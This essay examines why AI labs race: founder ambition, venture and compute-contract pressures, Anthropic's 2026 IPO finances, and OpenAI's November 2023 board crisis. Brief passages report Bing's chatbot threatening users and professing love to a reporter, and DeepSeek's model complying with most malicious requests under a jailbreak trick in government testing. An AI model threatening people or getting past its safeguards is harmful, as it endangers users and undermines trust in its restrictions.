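| Anthropic (2021) | Dario Amodei and six colleagues | Build leading models with more attention to safety | Yes |
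| xAI (2023) | Elon Musk, five years after leaving the board | Offer an alternative to OpenAI and Google | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Ilya Sutskever | Release nothing before a safe superintelligence | Not in products, but it competes for researchers and chips |
| Thinking Machines Lab (2025) | Mira Murati, former technology chief | Build AI that users can adapt and understand | Not at first; its first product adapted other developers' models |

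Amodei has said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to take people you trust and pursue your own. That is a reason to leave OpenAI, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to build frontier models. He says a safety-minded company needs to be at the frontier to study the most capable systems and influence how others behave.

Musk's actions are harder to explain by fear of AI alone. In March 2023 he registered xAI and also signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. The next month he told Fox News that he was starting late but would try to create a third option besides OpenAI and Google. These actions can be consistent, since a founder can want everyone to stop but refuse to stop alone. But in March 2023 xAI had no work to pause, so a pause would have set it back much less than it would have set back OpenAI.

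A split weakens the old company and adds a new one to the race. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the front-runner's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, the loss a team suffers when a rival wins. Suppose the front-runner has a capability of 1.0, its follower has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. The lead is then 0.4 and the safety level is 0.8. Now suppose some of the front-runner's best people leave to start a company. If the front-runner falls to 0.9 and the new company reaches 0.8, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the safety level to 0.2. Even if the new company fails, the loss of staff cuts the lead to 0.3 and the safety level to 0.6.

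If people leave the follower instead and their new company stays small, the front-runner's lead grows and the race becomes safer. On this reasoning, Anthropic's founders probably did the most to tighten the race, since they left the company that had just built the leading language model and became its closest competitor. Safety research that others copied may have offset some of this. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines have so far mattered more as rival employers. Splits do not always last, and some of Thinking Machines' co-founders have since left for Meta or returned to OpenAI.

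### "Misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars"

Zuckerberg said on the podcast *Access* in September 2025 that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of building too slowly was higher. If superintelligence became possible in three years and Meta had planned its data centres for five, he argued, the company would miss what he expects to be the most important technology in history.

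Sundar Pichai, a hired manager who runs Alphabet, had made almost the same argument as Zuckerberg to investors in July 2024. He said the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much, partly because Alphabet could use spare data centres for other things. The argument makes commercial sense for any large company that expects AI to replace its main products, whether or not a founder runs it. Zuckerberg's voting control matters because it lets him act on the argument for longer if investors disagree.

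Musk has spoken more about votes. In January 2024 he wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of its votes, and that he would otherwise prefer to build such products outside Tesla. In October 2025 he told investors that he did not want to build a "robot army" and then be ousted. He says his reason is safety, because a shareholder vote might put powerful machines in worse hands. But he also named 25% as his minimum in 2017, for a different company and before Tesla had any robots that could raise this concern. A stable preference for control explains both demands more simply than a judgment about the risks of a particular technology.

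The most direct example of a founder's ambition working against safeguards is Sergey Brin, Alphabet's co-founder. He stepped back from management in 2019 and returned to work on AI after ChatGPT appeared. In a February 2025 memo to the staff behind Gemini, Google's main AI model, he wrote that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and recommended a 60-hour week. He also complained that Google's products had too many filters and should trust users more. But the memo was not a company decision, and some filters block harmless requests, so removing one need not make a product more dangerous.

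### Are founders different from other chief executives?

Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, compared founder and professional chief executives in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies. Founders used more optimistic language in tweets and on calls with investors, and were more likely to forecast profits that were too high. They also tended to keep stock options that they could have cashed in at a profit, which suggests that they thought their shares were too cheap.

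The last two measures are the most useful, because optimistic language may just be salesmanship. A forecast can be proved wrong, and holding an option puts the founder's own money at risk. In a race, an overconfident leader would overestimate the chance of winning and underestimate the chance of an accident, and both errors would encourage the leader to move faster.

Founders also invest more. *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009) found that founder-run companies, which made up 11% of the largest listed American companies, spent more on research and on buildings and equipment than the rest. From 1993 to 2002 their shares beat comparable investments by 8.3% a year, or 4.4% after allowing for differences in industry and other characteristics. The extra spending therefore did not hurt shareholders on average. But shareholders' returns don't measure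 harm to everyone else, which is the main concern about AI.

Other research suggests that founders will give up wealth to stay in charge. In *The throne vs. the kingdom* (2017), Wasserman examined whether a founder still controlled the board or was still chief executive at 6,130 American start-ups. Each form of control was associated with a company value 17.1% to 22.0% lower. If the effects compound, a start-up whose founder kept both was worth roughly 31% to 39% less than one whose founder had given up both. The cause may partly run the other way, since investors are keener to take over a promising company and install a manager of their choice.

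These findings apply only loosely to frontier labs. Most of Wasserman's companies were small and private, and no study includes enough frontier labs for a statistical test. His results also suggest that a desire for control doesn't always cause escalation, since a company usually grows more slowly when its founder refuses outside money to keep control. Escalation is a greater danger when founders can raise enormous sums and still keep control, as Zuckerberg has done at Meta and Musk at xAI.

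Founders of AI labs are also a selected group. Someone who thought the technology was unlikely to work, or too dangerous to build, would not have started an AI lab. Founders' optimism about AI may come more from that selection than from being founders.

### Microsoft raced without a controlling founder

Microsoft had a professional chief executive, Satya Nadella, and no controlling shareholder when it entered the race. In June 2019 its technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in AI. He thought Microsoft was several years behind in the computing scale needed for machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted a deal with OpenAI, and Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment the next month. Gates, a founder, still sat on the board, but he owned about 1% of the shares and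 could not have forced the decision.

In February 2023 Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. Nadella told The Verge he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", meaning Google. Within days the chatbot had threatened some users and told a reporter it loved him, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. Microsoft had no controlling founder to push it, yet it had spent heavily and released a poorly tested product to challenge a rival.

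Still, Microsoft did not go as far as OpenAI wanted. In January 2025 it gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing and kept only a right of first refusal on new capacity. OpenAI could then order data centres from others on a scale Microsoft had not agreed to fund. Microsoft may have been more cautious because it was run by a manager answerable to ordinary shareholders rather than by a founder. But it would also have carried more of the loss if OpenAI failed to pay, and a sensible supplier limits its dependence on one customer.

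Microsoft's conduct suggests that competition is enough to make a company race. Ambition seems to have had more effect on how many companies joined the race. Anthropic and xAI exist because their founders refused to work under someone else or to leave AI development to their rivals.

### How to tell ambition from market pressure

If market pressure drives AI companies' spending, we would expect it to roughly follow customers' orders and the cost of capital, whoever runs the company. An ambitious founder would be expected to keep building even when orders fall short or investors object, and to turn down a merger that would benefit shareholders but end the founder's control. The best test would compare how a founder-led company and a manager-led one respond to the same bad news, such as a fall in demand for AI.

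A change of leadership within one company could also help show whether founder ambition causes escalation, but other things usually change at the same time. Brin returned to Google just as ChatGPT threatened its main business, so the company would probably have sped up without him. Internal records are better evidence. If they show that managers recommended a longer test and a founder overruled them without any new information about customers, ordinary market pressure would be a poor explanation for the decision.

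Founders most often claim that they want a good outcome, and a promise in OpenAI's 2018 Charter offers a way to test that claim. If a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Musk saw the draft and replied that it sounded fine, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A founder who wants only a good outcome gives up little by keeping this promise, but one who wants to win can find a reason why the rival doesn't qualify, because OpenAI decides whose values count as similar.

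A committed founder can also refuse risks that a hired manager would find hard to turn down. A manager who delays a profitable product may lose the job, but a founder with enough votes can keep it even if investors are angry. Brockman wrote in a 2018 email that OpenAI should not be willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", and that it didn't matter who won if everyone died. Writing a cautious email requires no sacrifice, so we would need cases in which founders gave something up to support this argument.

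*Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) says that Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT appeared months later and attracted a hundred million users, so Anthropic may have given up an enormous commercial lead. Nobody could know that at the time, and a young company may also have been unready to serve the public. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had become smaller. Its founders had been willing to give up being first, but they entered the market after a rival did.

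## How does investors' money create pressure to grow?

Anthropic had raised about $700 million when it kept its first Claude model off the market in 2022. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion, according to Business Today, and had promised suppliers several times that amount. Investors influence a lab's pace mostly in advance, by choosing which risks to fund and on what terms, and rarely order it to release a model.

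### Venture funds and long shots

Suppose a young company can follow one of two plans. The cautious plan has a 60% chance of tripling investors' money and otherwise loses it all, so its average return is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 times the investment. The ambitious plan has only a 10% chance of success but then returns 25 times the investment, for an average of 2.5 times. A founder whose wealth is all in this one company might sensibly prefer the cautious plan. A venture fund that backs 30 companies with ambitious plans makes a profit if at least two succeed, and the chance of that is 82% if the companies' results are independent.

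Neither average includes harm to anyone else. Suppose each company takes $1 billion and the ambitious plan carries a 2% chance of an accident that costs outsiders $50 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, while investors gain on average only $0.7 billion more than under the cautious plan. But shareholders can lose no more than they put in, so the accident costs the fund no more than any other failure that wipes out its investment.

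In *Risk-Seeking Governance*, Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue that venture capitalists overcome founders' caution with an unwritten bargain. The founder agrees to take large risks, and in return the investors let the founder sell some shares early if the company grows, keep the job if it struggles, and have a soft landing if it fails. Investors with a reputation for treating founders well win more deals, so they have reason not to supervise closely. In a shorter account of the theory, Broughman and Wansley write that such investors skip monitoring and indulge self-dealing, and that society may bear the risk without having agreed to it.

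Some AI start-ups have struggled without wiping out their investors. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a struggling AI lab, and paid it about $650 million, which allowed Inflection to repay its investors. Founders can also reduce their own financial risk by selling shares early. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders sold about $280 million of stock in the IPO, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. A founder with that much money can take more risk with the remaining shares, or give up income by holding back a profitable model.

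The theory describes early investors better than late ones. Anthropic's May 2026 funding round valued the company at $965 billion. Investors in that round would earn 25 times their money only if the company reached a value of about $24 trillion, so they were probably counting on steadier growth. They also had more to lose from a disaster than a fund that paid a few million dollars for its stake.

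Investors can restrain founders too. *Shining a Light on Founder Fraud and VC Litigation*, Epstein's review of research on start-ups, reports that companies with founder-controlled boards were 88% more likely to commit fraud than those where investors controlled or shared the board. This is a correlation, and fraud differs from releasing a risky model. Still, it fits Broughman and Wansley's account, in which the danger comes partly from investors who give up the power to say no.

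### Selling below cost

Predatory pricing means selling below cost to drive out rivals, then raising prices to recover the losses. The US Supreme Court has called it "rarely tried" and "rarely successful", and a plaintiff must show that the seller was likely to recover its losses. *Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023) argues that start-ups with venture funding still have a reason to try it, because their investors can profit by selling their shares to someone who expects the company to recover its losses, whether or not it does.

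Suppose a fund pays $100 million for 20% of a start-up, which then loses $500 million undercutting its rivals. If public investors later value the company at $5 billion because it seems to dominate the market, the fund's stake is worth $1 billion, ignoring any dilution. The fund can then sell its stake, and the new shareholders take on the risk that customers won't pay higher prices.

*Venture Predation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) uses Uber as its main example. According to the paper, venture money paid for low fares and attractive pay for drivers, which forced some taxi companies into bankruptcy. Fares later rose steadily. Uber reported its first annual operating profit for 2023, so the strategy was not hopeless as a business, but the company's early investors had been able to sell their shares since the 2019 IPO.

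In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or $2.60 of cost for every dollar of sales. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter on technology finance, takes these figures from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI has since cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that more cuts were possible, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

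A lab can make a large loss without selling anything below cost, because it spends heavily on research and training future models. Running a model of a given quality also tends to get cheaper, so a price cut may only pass on the saving. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. On those figures, its revenue now exceeds these costs, so predatory pricing is a poor explanation for its recent growth.

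### Money with conditions

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that reportedly let investors ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of the year. The $20 billion at risk was nearly as much as OpenAI's 2025 operating loss of $20.92 billion. OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025 and kept the full investment.

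These conditions concerned who would own OpenAI's profits and did not require it to release anything. But a board that has to find $20 billion elsewhere may feel less able to delay a product.

A revenue target is a more direct source of pressure. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. A lab might be slightly short of such a target with a new model almost ready. Two more weeks of testing would normally cost it two weeks of extra sales, but missing the target could cost it $30 billion. Google may never use this power, and Anthropic now has enough cash to do without the money, but a poorer lab would find the same clause much harder to ignore.

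Anthropic has also borrowed from a supplier, the chip company Broadcom, which is to receive up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic issued the full amount and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Anthropic keeps more cash for the next few years but needs a larger business to repay the debt when it falls due.

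### Contracts that need growing sales

Anthropic's largest obligations are compute commitments. An amendment to its prospectus on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. About $70.7 billion is due in the year from October 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to IBTimes UK. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements without fixed amounts. The table of obligations was blank until 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, so investors first saw a full total less than three weeks before trading began.

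Anthropic cannot cancel most of its computing contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft unless the supplier commits a serious breach, and it must pay even for capacity it doesn't use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Suppliers want that guarantee because they have to build data centres years before anyone knows how much capacity customers will use.

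How fast must sales grow to pay for all this? Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 17 quarters remain until the end of 2030. If revenue grows by the same fraction *q* each quarter and a share *a* of it can go on these contracts, then

16.96 × [(1 + *q*) + (1 + *q*)² + … + (1 + *q*)¹⁷] × *a* = 451.6.

If all revenue went to suppliers (*a* = 1), *q* would have to be about 4.8% a quarter, or 21% a year. If suppliers received 55% of revenue, as in early 2026, *q* would have to be about 10.8% a quarter, or 51% a year. At that rate, annual sales would approach $390 billion by the end of 2030, close to Alphabet's 2025 sales.

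OpenAI's figures are less certain. Altman said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 it reportedly told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The Paypers reports that OpenAI expected its annualised revenue (current sales projected over a full year) to reach $70 billion by the end of 2026. The comparison below applies the same method to OpenAI's plan and assumes total 2026 revenue of $40 billion.

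| Company | Computing bill to the end of 2030 | Annual growth needed if computing takes all revenue | Annual growth needed if computing takes 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $451.6 billion, under contract from October 2026 | 21% | 51% |
| OpenAI | About $600 billion, planned from the start of 2026 | About 35% | About 70% |

Both companies could cover part of the bill with cash or new investment, so they could survive without growing at these rates. The rates also don't look impossible, since Anthropic's revenue grew about 46% between the second and third quarters of 2026, four times the quarterly rate it needs at the 55% share.

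The contracts make a slowdown expensive. If Anthropic's sales stood still for one quarter and then resumed growing at 10.8% a quarter, the company would reach each later sales level a quarter late. It would take in about $80 billion less by the end of 2030, while its computing bills stayed the same. A pause in releases might not stop sales growth, since customers would still be using the existing models. But Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

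The third quarter gives some support to that claim. Growth slowed from its extraordinary spring rate, which Mowshowitz blames on a period when Anthropic's models were weaker compared with those of OpenAI and others. Costs also rose by more than sales did. Anthropic made an operating profit of close to $1 billion in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Its nine-month figures imply an operating loss of nearly $0.6 billion in the third, although sales rose by more than $5 billion. Anthropic had warned investors that later quarters might not stay profitable as compute commitments came due, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

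Pressure for revenue can also weaken safeguards unrelated to release dates. Mint reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who violated its terms of service. On nine-month revenue of $33 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, more than the company's operating loss of $1.26 billion for the period. Strict enforcement would therefore cost Anthropic a noticeable amount of money, even after savings on computing. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to remove violators, because some are probably rival labs that train their own models on Claude's answers.

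More computing capacity could also help safety research if the company chose to use it that way. Anthropic said it used 6% of its AI research and development computing power for safety in a sample week in July, according to The Indian Express. The company concedes in the prospectus that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

### When suppliers are also investors or rivals

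Anthropic's suppliers have several reasons to want it to grow. Amazon and Google compete with Anthropic, but they also own shares in it and resell Claude to their own customers. Google's cloud contract with Anthropic is worth at least $121.3 billion, and Amazon's is worth at least $110 billion. In May 2026 the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also invested, in a round that included $15 billion from large cloud companies, according to GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

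A chip supplier can profit from investing in an AI company that buys its chips, even if the shares become worthless. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic stock in the placement alongside the IPO. If a chip company makes 70 cents of gross profit on each dollar of sales, it recovers $10 billion once the investment has led to about $14 billion of extra orders. An ordinary shareholder gains from higher spending only if it makes the AI company more valuable, but the chip company also profits from the orders, so it has more reason to favour a large build-out. The calculation fails if chips are so scarce that another customer would have bought them anyway.

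OpenAI depended even more on one supplier. According to Cape Fear Advisors, nearly half of its $34 billion in costs in 2025, roughly $16 billion, went to Microsoft, which also held a large stake in the company.

In principle, owning a stake in a rival should make a company less desperate to win. Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, according to court documents cited by Fortune (2026). In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, suppose winning is worth 100 to Google, and both losing and a disaster are worth 0. A 14% share of Anthropic's prize raises the value of losing from 0 to 14 and lowers Google's enmity from 1 to 0.86. If Anthropic were ahead by 0.2, its safety level could rise only from 0.20 to about 0.23. Google's stake cannot make Anthropic less eager to win, because strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

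Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX is the oddest of these arrangements, since the two companies are direct rivals. In February 2026, Musk called Claude "misanthropic and evil". By May, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, for about $1.25 billion a month. Under later amendments, the price rises to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. That would be about $9.3 billion a quarter, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing and infrastructure in the first six months of 2026.

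SpaceX and Anthropic are competitors, but each now depends on the other. An unnamed customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. SpaceX can use the money to develop its own AI, so Anthropic's growth helps to finance a rival. Anthropic relies on Musk for computing capacity that its customers are already using.

The SpaceX contract puts less pressure on Anthropic than its maximum value of $120.5 billion suggests, because either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic wanted to slow down, it could give up this capacity within months, which it could not do under most of its other contracts. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term. He may have wanted to be able to take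 the chips back for xAI.

### Living up to the last valuation

According to GIC, Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February 2026. Its valuation rose to $965 billion in May and about $1.5 trillion at its IPO in November. Each increase made earlier investors richer, at least on paper, and meant the company had to grow more to satisfy the next investors.

An investor who buys Anthropic shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation and wants a return of 15% a year for five years needs the company to be worth about $3 trillion at the end. If the market then values it at 25 times annual profit, Anthropic must earn $120 billion a year. With a profit margin of 30%, this requires annual sales of about $400 billion, six times the annualised figure for the third quarter of 2026. The separate calculation based on the contracts gave almost the same number. An investor who would accept a lower return, or who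 expects higher margins, needs less growth.

Anthropic's accounting losses are a poor guide to the pressure on it to grow. It reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Investors can exchange these notes for shares, so the notes gain value when the company does. Accounting rules record that increase as a loss, even though no cash leaves the company.

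A private company gets a new valuation only when it raises money or lets shareholders sell, and it can postpone either if business is bad. As a listing approaches, investors revise their estimates much more often. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October. They lowered the figure to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and some considered $1.1 trillion after technology shares fell in November. A company in that position has an obvious reason to show strong sales and a competitive new model, although no public record shows that Anthropic changed a release because of the IPO.

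OpenAI faced the comparison too. While trying to secure investors before Anthropic's listing, it told them that growth had accelerated since the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to a source quoted by Reuters. The launch thus helped OpenAI raise money for the additional computing it needs for its next launch.

Investors also measure different things from the public. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies for investors, gave Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 in June. Revenue quality counted for 25% of the score, capital efficiency, governance and the durability of the company's advantages for 20% each, and independence in computing for 15%. Safety had no separate weight, though it can improve such a score indirectly by attracting customers or preventing lawsuits.

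Amodei seems aware of the danger of a high valuation. Days before the IPO, he told the head of JPMorgan that the best advice he had received was never to let the company be worth a dollar more than its real value. Anthropic then priced its shares above the range it had announced. On 25 November they closed at $82.79, just below the offering price of $83. Investors who had bought at $111.50 on the first day had by then lost about a quarter of their money.

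### Labs with patient or internal money

If investors' demands were the main cause of racing, labs that don't face those demands should behave differently. Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, fits that expectation. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 and about $2 billion more by April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, without a product or revenue. Its backers included venture funds, Alphabet and Nvidia, so even conventional investors will wait if a founder with a strong enough reputation asks them to.

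Sutskever said in November 2025 that staying out of the market spared his company, Safe Superintelligence, some difficult trade-offs. He had also become more open to releasing AI gradually, because he thought people needed to see what it could do. The company's approach is inexpensive by industry standards. All the money it had raised by spring 2025 would pay for about one month of the computing capacity Anthropic is renting from SpaceX. A lab that wants to train and sell the largest models needs far more, and few investors would provide hundreds of billions of dollars without expecting sales.

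DeepSeek is evidence against putting too much blame on investors. The Chinese lab grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose co-founder, Liang Wenfeng, used the fund's resources to pay for it. Liang said in a 2023 interview that venture capitalists wanted quick commercial results and a way to sell their stakes, which did not suit a research lab. DeepSeek had no outside investors when it released its R1 model in January 2025, so it did not have to justify a funding round or repay a venture fund.

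DeepSeek still moved quickly and put pressure on its competitors. Altman responded to R1 by writing that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", a rare case of a chief executive naming a rival's model as the reason for an earlier launch. DeepSeek's safeguards were also weak. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its restrictions, compared with 8% for American models. As an American agency, the center has an interest in that comparison, but the gap is large.

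Alphabet and Meta have spent enormous sums on AI development, much of it from advertising profits, so companies can race without venture investors. Outside money seems to matter more for its scale, which lets companies without an established business compete with those that have one.

### Can a rich company afford to wait?

Money can also relieve the pressure to release early, because a company with years of cash can finish tests that a start-up with three months of cash may have to cut short. Amodei said on the day of the listing that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that he has also argued that safety and sales go together, because businesses want models they can control and understand.

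Anthropic can afford to wait. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Mowshowitz calculates that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, so it had spent very little of its investors' money. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the underwriters had also bought all of their optional shares. Including those shares and the private placement but not the founders' sales, the company raised nearly $118 billion before fees. Added to the September balance, that makes about $250 billion.

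If Anthropic's sales never grew again, revenue at the third-quarter rate would total $288 billion by the end of 2030, about $163 billion less than its contracts require by then. The $250 billion would cover the gap and leave about $86 billion for wages and everything else. Those other costs ran at about $16 billion a year in the first half of 2026, or $68 billion over the whole period, so Anthropic could just about survive more than four years without growth. Its remaining $449 billion of commitments extends to 2045 and averages only about $30 billion a year. The estimate leaves out debt repayments and the growth of other costs since June, and Anthropic would have little left to train new models.

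Anthropic has already used some of this freedom, if its prospectus is accurate. The company told investors that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express. It disclosed this shortly before asking them for a record sum, and they still ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available.

A short delay need not frighten investors who expect growth to resume. But if a long delay kept Anthropic's sales at the third-quarter rate, with the same 30% margin and a price of 25 times profit, the company would be worth about $510 billion. It could still pay its bills, but shareholders who bought at the IPO would have lost about two-thirds of their money.

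## What power did OpenAI's nonprofit keep over its chief executive and investors?

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could sell investors a claim on future profits, while the board of its nonprofit parent stayed in charge of the whole organisation and chose the chief executive. The nonprofit had relied on donations since 2015 and could not raise enough to pay for the computing its founders expected to need. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, notes that OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

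### Capped profits and a promise to help a rival

OpenAI capped how much each investor and employee could earn, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. For first-round investors, the cap was 100 times their investment. Later investors negotiated their own caps, which OpenAI expected to be lower. If Microsoft had the same cap as the first investors, it could earn up to $1.3 trillion on its $13 billion investment, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the largest companies in the world.

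A cap on returns can change which risks an investor prefers. Suppose one plan has a 10% chance of returning 50 times the investment and another has a 1% chance of returning 1,000 times. Without a cap, the plans return an average of 5 and 10 times the investment, so the second looks better. A cap of 100 times lowers the second plan's average to 1, so the investor prefers the first. But OpenAI's cap didn't reduce a 25-fold or 50-fold return, so investors still had strong reason to want the company to grow fast.

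Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and only those without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI's commercial licences, including Microsoft's, excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built it. In principle, the board could vote to end Microsoft's access to the most valuable technology.

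In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a company that kept the 2018 Charter's promise to help a careful rival that was close to AGI would have an enmity of zero toward that rival. But the rival could not sue if OpenAI's board wrongly decided that it didn't qualify for help. Under Delaware law, typically only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties.

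### Five days in November 2023

By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive. Altman had no supervoting stock to protect him, and Microsoft had no seat on the board.

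At noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call and learned that Sutskever and the three outside directors had dismissed him. They told Brockman that he was no longer chairman but could keep his job. Microsoft found out minutes before the public did. The board's announcement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that evening, and three senior researchers followed him.

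On Saturday OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the board had fired Altman because of a breakdown in communication with him, not because of malfeasance or the company's financial, safety or security practices. By then, investors were pressing for Altman's return.

On Sunday, Altman came to the office on a visitor's badge to negotiate. His supporters wanted the directors to resign, and the talks failed. That night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Just before midnight, Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

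On Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. Sutskever also signed, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. According to the letter, the directors had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Shear wrote the same day that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

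Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor and economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman gave up their seats, and Altman accepted an inquiry into his conduct. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after the inquiry ended.

The employees had a great deal of money at stake that week. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, was about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. After the dismissal, outside investors started to withdraw from such deals and considered marking their OpenAI shares down to zero. Thrive completed its purchase in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, compared with $29 billion a year earlier. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier valuation were now worth about $2.8 million. (*Amoral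 Drift* puts the rise at nearly 300%, but it is 176%.)

### What the directors said afterwards

Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the directors had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. In a podcast interview in May 2024, she said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. If she is right, the board could not supervise the company because it didn't know what the company was doing.

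In sworn testimony for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of its evidence came from Murati. Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He conceded that he had accepted some of Murati's claims without checking them, and that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

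He also testified that the directors talked to Anthropic that weekend about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. He opposed the merger, and it did not happen. It would have been a drastic version of the help that the Charter promises a careful rival, though nobody claimed that Anthropic met the typical condition for that help, which is being within two years of AGI.

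OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's removal. The firm concluded that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It found that a loss of trust led to the removal, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or letting Altman respond. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't compare the full findings with Toner's accusations.

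None of these accounts shows the board trying to stop a particular model. The episode is therefore better evidence about whether a nonprofit board could remove a chief executive it no longer trusted than about whether it could have slowed development while he kept his job.

### Did employees and Microsoft defeat the board's legal power?

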